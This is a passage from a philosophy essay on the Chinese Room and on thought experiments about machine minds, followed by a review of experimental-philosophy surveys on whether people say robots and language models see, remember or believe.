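Searle also imagined a gymnasium full of people who act as the units of a neural network, none of whom understands Chinese. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, replied that no neuron understands English either. They also calculated that a fair simulation of a brain with 10¹¹ neurons and about 10³ connections each would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought that if somebody did assemble such a system, we should presume it would think unless we learned otherwise.

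### The luminous room

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, but denied that anyone could learn from it whether a program is ever enough for a mind. To show why, they compared his argument to one that someone might have made in the 1860s against James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

| | The Chinese Room | The luminous room |
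|---|---|---|
| First premise | Programs only manipulate symbols by their form | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Second premise | Minds have states with meaning | Light is essentially luminous |
| Third premise | Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough for meaning | Forces are not enough for luminousness |
| Conclusion | Programs are not enough for minds | Electricity and magnetism are not enough for light |

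A critic of Maxwell supports the third premise about light by describing a man waving a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch black.

The critic is wrong because the man is waving the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. If he waves it once a second, the radiation has a wavelength of 300,000 kilometres, while the wavelength of visible light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The room does contain radiation of the same kind as light, but no eye could detect it.

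The comparison is a good reason not to accept Searle's third premise just because it looks obvious, but it gives no reason to think the premise is false. Physicists had equations for electromagnetic waves and later built receivers that detected the invisible ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of understanding, or an instrument that would detect a faint trace of it in a room full of paper.

Searle could also say that waves have physical effects, while a program is purely formal and can't cause anything. But a running program is a physical process. Chalmers made this point with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are just symbols, symbols aren't enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake.

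It is still unclear which effects a running program can produce. Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a cow's udder gives no milk. In a 1982 exchange with him in The New York Review of Books, Dennett pointed out that a computer running an oil refinery really controls the refinery rather than simulating control. If remembering doesn't require experience, remembering where the keys are seems more like controlling a refinery than like making milk. Someone who thinks remembering does require experience will find milk the better comparison.

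### When the usual regularities fail

People who give sensible answers in Chinese ordinarily also have bodies, childhoods and other interests, so we never have to decide which of these matter to their understanding. The Chinese Room removes nearly all of them and keeps only the answers.

In *On knowing what we would say*, first published in 1964, Fodor (1971) argues that a fluent speaker can tell us what people would say in fairly familiar situations, but that we have no reason to trust answers about situations where things that have always gone together no longer do. What we would say then would depend on which new beliefs and theories we had adopted by that time, and knowing English doesn't enable anyone to predict that.

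W. V. O. Quine made a similar complaint about science-fiction cases. He doubted that words have any "logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with" (quoted in Meier 2022, *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?*). This is close to Waismann's point about open texture, but Fodor's worry is a little different. Even if we feel quite sure of a verdict about a strange case, our confidence may come from habits that worked only because the usual regularities held.

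Kathleen Wilkes developed the objection in her book *Real People* (1988). If a philosopher asks us to imagine that people split like amoebae, we need to know how often they split, whether they can predict it, and who then owns the house or serves the prison sentence. Their world would differ from ours in so many ways that we can't say what they would mean by "the same person". In *Personal Identity and Thought-Experiments*, Gendler (2002) argues that we are likely to judge such cases badly because they remove facts that are central to how we use the concept.

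The best answer to these objections is that imagined cases differ in how much else they change. A robot with a working camera but no green light on its head poses no difficulty, because hardly anything else depends on the light. Joan's lucky story about her ninth birthday is unusual, but people with damaged memories do sincerely tell invented stories, and some of those stories must contain true details. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity (2017)* defends even some of the cases Wilkes rejected, on the grounds that thought experiments work by having us build a mental model of a situation.

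Our judgment about an imagined case deserves less trust the more the case removes what we normally rely on to judge, and the Chinese Room removes a lot. Singers who learn an aria by sound can sing in a language they don't understand, but they couldn't answer questions about the aria in that language, whereas the person in the Chinese Room answers questions in Chinese.

### From an imagined machine to a real one

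If the verdict on the Chinese Room is right, running the program isn't sufficient for understanding. It doesn't follow that any particular computer understands nothing, because the computer may also meet other conditions that, together with running the program, are sufficient.

Searle drew a conclusion about an actual machine when he wrote that Schank's computer understands nothing because it "has nothing more than I have" in the room. The imagined case can't establish the further premise that the computer has nothing more. A real system might have connections to the world that the man in the room lacks, and Fodor suggested in 1980 that the right connections could give a computer beliefs. Searle allowed that materials other than neurons might produce a mind and called this an empirical question. Dennett asked how anyone would investigate it, since Searle also held that a machine could control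 a body exactly as a brain does without having a mind.

The same restriction applies to more favourable cases. Martin and Deutscher's example of creatures with metal boxes doesn't show that the household robot uses its store the way the creatures use their boxes.

An imagined case can still support a conclusion about a real system if someone shows that the real system works like the imagined one in the relevant respect. If engineers inspected a chatbot and found that it only looked up whole replies in a table, the verdict on Blockhead would apply to it directly. That conclusion would require both the verdict and the inspection.

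### How the story is told

In his published letter, Dennett admitted that he and Hofstadter had misquoted Searle five times. Searle had written that a man together with "bits of paper" could hardly understand Chinese, and Dennett and Hofstadter misquoted the phrase as "a few slips of paper". Dennett denied that the misquotation made any difference, but complained that "bits of paper" made the systems reply sound silly. He suggested imagining the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff instead. Searle answered that size was irrelevant because a library could no more attach meaning to the symbols than the man could.

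Wording affects how plausible the systems reply sounds, and even a single verb can matter. Dennett had said that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that a person digests pizza but their stomach doesn't. Dennett replied that the comparison fails if we change "digest" to "enjoy", because no part of a person enjoys pizza.

A familiar voice can have the opposite effect. Hofstadter and Dennett mention the telephone service that used to announce the time in a recorded woman's voice, and imagine a child wondering how anyone could stand such a boring job. If the same program spoke through both the friendly-voiced household robot and a contraption of beer cans and string, many of us would probably be more willing to say that the robot remembered something.

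Searle also told his story in the first person, so we imagine his bafflement from the inside and see the system only from the outside. There is some reason to think this matters. Dilip Ninan (2021) discusses Bernard Williams's observation about stories in which people appear to swap bodies. If we imagine it happening to us, we tend to think we stay with our bodies, but if we imagine it happening to someone else, we tend to think he goes wherever his memories and character go. *Imagination, Thought Experiments, and Personal Identity* (Omoge 2023) examines Shaun Nichols's proposal that our imagination responds peculiarly to cases told with "I". Both discussions concern personal identity, so applying them to the Chinese Room is a guess.

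We can guard against such effects by retelling a case in several ways and trusting only the verdict that stays the same. But it is hard to change the wording without changing the facts. "It looks up its answers in a table" sounds dismissive, but it is also an important fact about Blockhead. If we describe the Chinese Room neutrally, as a very large system whose parts change state according to rules, the description also fits the brain on many views, and the verdict that the room understands nothing largely disappears. Searle would say that the neutral description leaves out what matters.

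### Cases that point in opposite directions

The philosopher Paul Thagard has proposed that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. Several could serve as the opposite of the Chinese Room. Cole imagined that each of his neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing. The neurons would find it incredible that exchanging chemicals could produce someone who understands English. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science-fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

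Counting such cases on each side would be a poor way to decide. We can sometimes do better by asking what each one is supposed to refute. Cole's case refutes the inference that a system doesn't understand English if none of its parts do. Searle's case is meant to refute the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. Both could succeed, since the neurons in Cole's case belong to somebody who understands English and so don't show that a room full of paper understands anything.

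Other pairs of imagined cases conflict more directly. Suppose surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. He goes on talking as before, and most of us find it hard to say when he would stop meaning what he says, or why. Now suppose someone builds a copy of a Chinese speaker's brain from water pipes, with one connection for each synapse and a man to turn the valves. Searle thought it obvious that this system wouldn't understand Chinese. If organisation is what matters, we should judge both systems alike. Many people are inclined to judge them differently, and there is no agreed method for deciding which judgment to give up. The pair is still useful because anyone who keeps both judgments has to explain what chips have that pipes lack.

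### Are verdicts better than they look?

Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), defends the use of imagined cases by arguing that it requires no special faculty. A verdict about a case is a judgement about what would be true if the case were real, and we make such judgements all the time. The robot's owner judges that if she had left her keys on the hook, she would have seen them on her way out. She imagines the situation and uses what she knows about the hall to work out what would have followed. Williamson thinks philosophers do the same with Gettier's or Searle's cases, so anyone who distrusts all the philosophers' verdicts will have to distrust hers too.

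Herman Cappelen offered a different defence in *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012). He denied that philosophers rest their conclusions on intuitions at all, and he thinks the famous papers contain arguments for their verdicts. Searle's paper fits this only in part. He called it "quite obvious" that he wouldn't understand the stories, and Block commented that the argument depended on intuitions for its force. But Searle also argued that he couldn't learn from the rules what any symbol stands for, and we can examine that reason without relying on our intuitions about the room.

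Machery's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) is the most thorough attack on the method. He agrees with Williamson that verdicts come from ordinary capacities, but he thinks philosophers' cases tend to have features that make those capacities unreliable. The cases are unusual, they separate things that normally go together, and they surround the relevant facts with a vivid story. On this view, being good at everyday judgements doesn't guarantee good verdicts about the Chinese Room. Surveys suggest that verdicts vary with who is asked and how the case is presented. Machery concludes that we should usually suspend judgement about such cases.

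Machery can also reply to Cappelen that an argument for a verdict needs premises, which may themselves rest on verdicts about other cases. But only some premises do. For example, the man in the Chinese room recognises symbols by their shapes because the case is described that way, and it is a fact about brains that no neuron understands English.

Machery's criticism is most damaging when philosophers use a verdict to show what understanding or memory must be in every possible world, and less so when they use a case to find out which conditions somebody is relying on, as Haugeland did with Searle. *Conceptual and Linguistic Analysis* argues that we can give up conceptual analysis and still keep hypothetical cases. Machery himself wants to keep studying concepts, but by experiment. This more modest study of concepts may be all we need for words such as "remember", whose use with machines is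 still unsettled.

### Building the machine instead

In 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room because it assumed a program so far beyond existing technology that it amounted to science fiction. That complaint is now out of date, since Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They suggest that philosophers can see these models as "thought experiments brought to life". So we might study existing models instead of imagined machines.

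Using real models would help with some of these difficulties. A real model has a definite size, speed and inner organisation, which a description of an imagined machine can leave out. We can also put a real model in a new situation and see what it does, instead of imagining it. For example, researchers trained models only on text in which every subject stood next to its verb, and found that the models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. This is much like turning one of Hofstadter and Dennett's knobs, except that the result doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. Wilkes's objection is also weaker for real models, because companies already copy chatbots, so we don't have to guess how the world would have to change for one to divide in two.

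Building a machine doesn't settle which criteria it has to meet. Millière and Buckner describe a network that Lake and Baroni trained on many randomly generated miniature languages to teach it to work out a new language's rules from a few examples. It followed new instructions as accurately as people did, and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations and concluded that it hadn't really grasped the rules. Both sides could test the network as much as they liked, but they still disagreed, partly because one side compared it with people, who are sometimes unsystematic, and the other with an ideal follower of rules.

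Real machines are also as strange as many imagined ones. A model can answer chemistry questions better than most chemists but still lose track of a conversation. In people, such expertise and the ability to follow a conversation go together, so Fodor's and Gendler's worries apply to this model too. Presentation may matter even more for real machines than for imagined ones, because a real chatbot talks to us directly, and an engineer who says that it "remembers" or merely "retrieves" is already encouraging a verdict on whether it has memory.

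Asking a machine whether it understands doesn't help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT said in 2024 that it understood English words. When then asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it said that the argument did apply and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text presumably included much discussion of Searle, so it might have given either answer whether or not it understood anything.

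Studying existing machines also can't show which of the features they all share are necessary for a mental state such as belief. Today's leading language models, for example, all learned from enormous amounts of human writing. If we decide that some of them have beliefs, examining them won't tell us whether a machine that had never learned from writing could have beliefs too. Engineers might one day build such a machine. Until they do, we can only imagine it, and our judgment about it will be open to the same doubts as our judgment about the Chinese Room.

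## What surveys of people's judgements show

Philosophers who test a condition against an imagined case often report what "we" would say without asking anyone outside their profession. If ordinary usage determines what counts as seeing, remembering or believing, other speakers' judgements are evidence too. Researchers usually collect these judgements by giving people a short story, called a vignette, and asking how much they agree with a statement about it.

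### Seeing the actual clock

Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke, in *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception*, put cases like Grice's to 140 people, mostly students, from a pool of volunteers at the University of Warwick. They excluded seven people with training in philosophy and 65 who got a comprehension question wrong, which left 68. Each person read six cases in random order and rated statements such as "You see the actual snake" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 10 (agree strongly). These are the average ratings for five of the cases:

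| Case | What happens | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A mirror hides the pillar in front of you and reflects another just like it | 2.1 |
| Dog | There is a dog in front of you, but your headset shows a similar dog behind you | 2.4 |
| Clock | A scientist stimulates your brain so that it looks as if there is a clock in front of you, and there is one | 4.4 |
| Snake | A drug makes it look as if there is a snake in front of you, and there is one | 4.7 |
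| Tomato | You look at a tomato in the normal way | 9.4 |

On Grice's view, you don't see the actual object in any of the first four cases, because it doesn't help to cause your experience. People largely agreed with him about the pillar and the dog, but they were divided about the snake, with 22 per cent choosing 1 and 21 per cent choosing 10. For the clock, 25 per cent chose 1 and 15 per cent chose 10. Roberts and colleagues conclude that people firmly accept only a "no blocker" condition, under which nothing physical may stand between the viewer and the object.

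Another possible explanation is that some people may have agreed that you see the snake because they assumed it was affecting your eyes in the usual way. Neither the clock story nor the snake story says that your eyes have stopped working, and a drug that makes it look as if there is a snake needn't prevent you from seeing a real one. The mirror and the headset rule out this assumption. Roberts and colleagues consider a similar suggestion, that people took the drug to be helping the snake to cause the experience, and reply that the words "as it happens" present the match as a coincidence. But the drug's effect could match the snake by coincidence while the snake was also visible. A version in which the scientist first disconnects your optic nerves would be a better test.

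Some philosophers hold that a conceptual truth is "relatively immediately acknowledgeable by any person, whatever their education", and the results suggest that the causal condition is not a conceptual truth in this sense. The results are weaker evidence against the more modest view that causal dependence is one criterion for seeing, since at least half of the participants rated the clock and snake statements at 4 or below.

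The survey's results reveal little about Lewis's condition. Two of the vignettes, Dog and Clock, stated explicitly that things would have looked the same without the object. Stating this made no significant difference to the ratings, but people may have assumed it in the other two cases as well. None of the cases separates causation from counterfactual dependence as the Censor does, so the survey can't be used to decide between Lewis's verdict and Le Catt's.

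### A robot that sees red but feels no pain

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) asked people about a simple robot called Jimmy, which has a video camera, wheels and grasping arms. In one story, Jimmy has to put a red box in front of a door and correctly picks it out from boxes of other colours. In another, the red box gives Jimmy an electric shock, and Jimmy doesn't try to move it again. Other people read the same stories about a student called Timmy. People answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", with the name changed for Timmy, on a scale from 1 (clearly no) to 7 (clearly yes). The analysis covered 372 people with philosophical training and 231 without, each of whom judged one story.

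| Average answer | Philosophers | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| The robot saw red | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| The robot felt pain | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| The student saw red | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| The student felt pain | 6.4 | 6.2 |

Philosophers tend to treat seeing red and feeling pain as the same sort of state, because there is something it is like to be in either. If other people classified states this way, they would have said that Jimmy did both or neither. Sytsma and Machery therefore concluded that most people don't have the philosophers' concept of conscious experience.

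People who said that Jimmy saw green may only have meant that he detected the colour, which would leave open whether they think seeing requires experience. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols tested this by letting people tick any of several statements that seemed right. Only 7 of 25 people (28 per cent) ticked "Jimmy saw green", while others ticked statements such as "Jimmy identified the green box". But only 16 of 28 ticked "Timmy saw green", and only half said that Timmy detected green, even though he is a normal student who had just picked out the green box.

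Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, suspected that the list of answers was putting people off. He repeated the study four times, with between 85 and 127 people each time:

1. With nearly the same list, 42 per cent said that Jimmy "saw blue".
2. When the statement was "Jimmy saw the blue box", which matched the wording of the other options, slightly more than half ticked it.
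3. When this statement came first in the list, the share rose again.
4. When he also removed the option "detected", a clear majority ticked "saw".

The first rise, from 28 to 42 per cent, could have been chance. The later results are more convincing, and they show that we can learn very little from a percentage based on a single version of the question. They also support the claim that many people will say a simple robot sees, even when they can say instead that it identified or located the box.

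These surveys don't show what people mean by "sees". In *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, Sytsma (2018) tries to answer the objection that people were using "seeing red" in a purely informational way. If they were, that would be a problem for Sytsma and Machery's conclusion about consciousness, but it would help the household robot's owner. She could ask whether the robot saw her keys without asking whether it has experiences, provided that people have an ordinary sense of "see" that covers picking up information through a camera.

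The other possibility is that people think Jimmy does have visual experiences, in which case experience could still be a criterion for seeing. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the study across cultures. Wyrwa (2022) reports in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* that they also asked whether the robot was "experiencing red", and that people tended to say it was, while still denying that it experienced pain. Sytsma explains this by saying that most people think of red as a property of the box, which a robot can detect, and of pain as something in an injured body. If so, even "experiencing red" may not mean to them what it means to a philosopher. Wyrwa argues that two or three mental states are too few to reveal whether people have a general concept of conscious experience, and regards the question as open.

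What people say about sight also may not hold for the other senses. Sytsma and Machery asked 101 people in classrooms whether a robot smelled different things. The average rating was 4.1 for both banana and vomit, close to the middle of the scale, but 5.3 for isoamyl acetate, a chemical that smells of bananas. They proposed that people deny robots only pleasant or unpleasant states, and that an unfamiliar name has no such associations. Sytsma later gave up this explanation. Whatever the right explanation is, changing the name of a smell shouldn't change whether a robot can smell it, so these ratings are poor evidence about the criteria for smelling.

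People seem stricter about sensations in general. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, described robots of silicon and steel with exactly the same behavioural dispositions as certain living creatures. People largely denied that the robots would have the sensations they attributed to the creatures. This is evidence that, in ordinary usage, the right behaviour isn't enough for sensation, but it doesn't show the same for belief.

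### Remembering what never happened

Researchers have surveyed people's judgements about memory much less. *Experimental philosophy of memory* (2021) reviews the few existing studies, several of them then unpublished, and reports the direction of their results but not their samples or average ratings. It notes that defenders and opponents of the causal theory of memory both assume it fits ordinary usage better than its rivals do, though hardly anyone had tested this assumption.

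The study most relevant to the causal condition is about relearning, as in Martin and Deutscher's story of Kent, who hears about his own accident from a friend. In preliminary results, people did not treat such cases as clear instances of either memory or merely apparent memory. If this holds up, it counts against using Kent as a decisive counterexample. But an intermediate average can arise because everyone is unsure, or because half are confident that Kent remembers and half that he doesn't, as with Roberts and colleagues' snake. Only the first pattern would suggest that the concept of memory doesn't clearly settle such cases.

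Vilius Dranseika found that people will say someone "remembers" events that never happened, such as events in a dream or in an artificially implanted memory. The dream cases are weak evidence against an accuracy condition on memory, because a woman who remembers being chased in a dream may be right about what she dreamed. The implanted memories are a better test, but people may be describing the case as it seems to the person in it, much as we might say that a feverish man "saw" spiders on the ceiling.

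Dranseika, Sarah Robins and Kourken Michaelian then distinguished two kinds of accuracy. A memory is true if it matches the event, and authentic if it matches the person's experience of the event. If the green car looked blue to Sutton and Windhorst's crash witness and she later pictures it as blue, her memory is authentic but false. If she pictures it as green, her memory is true but inauthentic. People were more inclined to call the authentic but false kind a memory. This supports an idea behind the causal theory, that remembering means keeping something from one's own experience, and suggests that accuracy about the event matters less than many philosophers have supposed. But it isn't direct evidence for a causal condition, since a picture could match the original experience by luck.

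People also seem ready to drop the requirement that the rememberer had the experience. In Dranseika's science-fiction stories, one person's memory is transferred to another, and people were willing to say that the recipient remembers. By this usage, the second household robot, loaded with a copy of the first one's state, would remember seeing the keys in the drawer, although Martin and Deutscher would deny it. This seems to challenge the previous awareness condition as an account of the ordinary word "remember". However, the stories describe what is transferred as a "memory", and a reader who accepts that description has nearly accepted that the recipient remembers.

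### Knowing without believing

Some early evidence about belief concerns companies. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural sentences about the Acme Corporation sounded. *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, by Sytsma and Machery, reports a repeat of this study with 51 people in Pittsburgh, using a scale from 1 (clearly weird) to 7 (clearly natural). "Acme Corporation believes that its profit margin will soon increase" averaged 5.8, and a sentence about what Acme knows averaged 5.6. "Acme Corporation is feeling excruciating pain" averaged 1.6.

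Knobe and Prinz thought that people ascribe beliefs to companies but don't think companies are conscious. Sytsma and Machery offered a simpler explanation, that a company can't do what somebody in pain does. They gave another 22 people sentences about actions, and the answers split the same way. The sentence about building a new factory averaged 6.7, and the one about eating a burrito averaged 1.2.

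If people ascribe belief to anything capable of the right sort of behaviour, whatever it is made of, that fits Schwitzgebel's view of belief quite well. But a sentence can sound natural without being literally true. Newspapers say that the White House believes something without meaning that the building does. The survey shows that people don't restrict "believes" to individual living creatures in ordinary speech, but not that they think Acme has a belief over and above those of its managers.

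Surveys about language models give a different result. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, asked American adults without expertise in AI how capable these models are of various things, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). In November 2024, 470 people rated 40 items. In August 2025, another 604 people rated ten of them:

| Items | 2024 average | 2025 average |
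|---|---|---|
| Knowing things, remembering things, reasoning, doing computations, having intelligence | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Holding beliefs, having thoughts, having intentions, having free will, being self-aware | 2.1 | 2.2 |

People rated models high on a group of abilities that includes knowing and remembering, and low on a group that includes holding beliefs. Chen, Kim and colleagues also ranked individual items in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, a shorter account of the 2024 survey. Of the 13 items they classed as perceptual or cognitive, people who had watched no video about the models rated remembering highest and seeing second lowest.

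These ratings are a problem for Cappelen and Dever's argument that anything that knows something also believes it. If people think that models know a great deal and believe almost nothing, then either they reject that link or they use one of the words in a special sense. The second seems more likely. "Holding beliefs" suggests religious or political convictions, and many people would rate a model low for those while agreeing that it believes Paris is the capital of France. "Knowing things" could just mean containing information, as when we say that a satnav knows the way. Researchers could test this by asking people about particular facts, using both "knows that" and "believes that" for each one. Without such tests, the ratings are weak evidence that models fail any criterion for belief.

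Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found a similar division between thinking and experience in ratings by 529 people. They rated ChatGPT's ability to think above that of infants, animals and robots, but not above that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of everything except robots.

### Do people mean it?

Some people who attribute beliefs to an AI system in a survey may only be using a convenient way of talking. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. This suggests that many people would take back "ChatGPT believes it" if challenged, though Cappelen and Dever may be right that people stand by "ChatGPT answered me". Few surveys ask respondents whether they stand by their answers, though such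 a question would be easy to add.

The questions may also rest on an assumption that respondents don't share. Peressini, in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, points out that asking whether a robot sees red may make sense only to someone who already regards robots as capable of having experiences. Someone who doesn't may instead answer the closest question that makes sense to them.

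How researchers count the answers also matters. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of 300 people in a US survey attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. In a University of Waterloo press release, one of the researchers, Clara Colombatto, said that for most of the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality". The 67 per cent figure could still be consistent with the very low ratings for emotions and self-awareness in Chen and colleagues' surveys, because "some level" could cover anyone who chose more than the minimum. If two thirds of people chose 2 on a seven-point scale and the rest chose 1, the average would be only 1.7.

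In the 2024 survey, Chen and colleagues also tested how easily the ratings change by first showing some people a video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as companions. These people gave average ratings of 5.0 for cognitive abilities and 2.2 for emotional ones, compared with 4.5 and 1.6 for everyone else. In Stone's study, by contrast, the framing of a news story made no difference. A few minutes of video can't have changed what "remember" means, so it must have changed what people think models can do or how generously they use the scale. Both groups rated cognitive abilities far above emotional ones, and that order is better evidence of how people use the words than the exact figures are.

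Philosophers use "zombie" for an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma (2021) found that people's verdicts about such a creature depended partly on whether the description called it a "zombie" or a "duplicate". Film zombies are mindless, and readers apparently assume some of that mindlessness even when the description rules it out. This undermines the use of zombie verdicts as evidence that behaviour and physical make-up could be just like ours without experience, though it doesn't show that the verdicts are false. *Response to Sytsma and Roberts Allen Schmidtke* (2019) recommends supplementing questionnaires with eye-tracking, which can help detect the inferences readers make automatically from a word.

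### Whose verdicts should count

Philosophers and other people gave different answers about Jimmy. The philosophers' answers might deserve more weight because philosophers have thought harder about such cases, so Sytsma and Machery tested whether more thought would lead other people to agree with the philosophers. In one study they measured how inclined people were to override a quick first answer, and in another they made the print hard to read so that people had to read the story slowly. Most people still said that Jimmy saw blue, and more reflective people were no less likely to say so.

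Philosophers are probably better at keeping to what a story stipulates. Nearly half of Roberts and colleagues' participants without philosophical training got at least one comprehension question wrong. But philosophers have also learned theories. Someone taught that seeing red is a conscious state has a reason, unrelated to how English speakers use "see", to deny that Jimmy sees red. So the philosophers' lower rating for Jimmy isn't good evidence that everyone else is misusing the word.

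In the philosophy of memory, the dispute is partly about what a theory of memory is for. Markus Werning and Sen Cheng think it would be "rather futile" to have a notion of episodic memory that matched our intuitions and usage but didn't pick out a natural kind. They give psychologists' findings more weight than anyone's judgement about Kent. Sven Bernecker, who defends a causal theory, admits that relying on intuition is problematic but relies on it anyway. *Experimental philosophy of memory* suggests that surveys should interest both sides, since scientists also start from an everyday concept of memory and need to know whether everyone shares it.

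Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) note in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that the public's attributions of experience to AI often differ from expert opinion. The public has no special authority on whether a model is conscious. But surveying buyers is a better way to learn what they will expect from a robot that "remembers" than consulting a psychologist's theory of memory.
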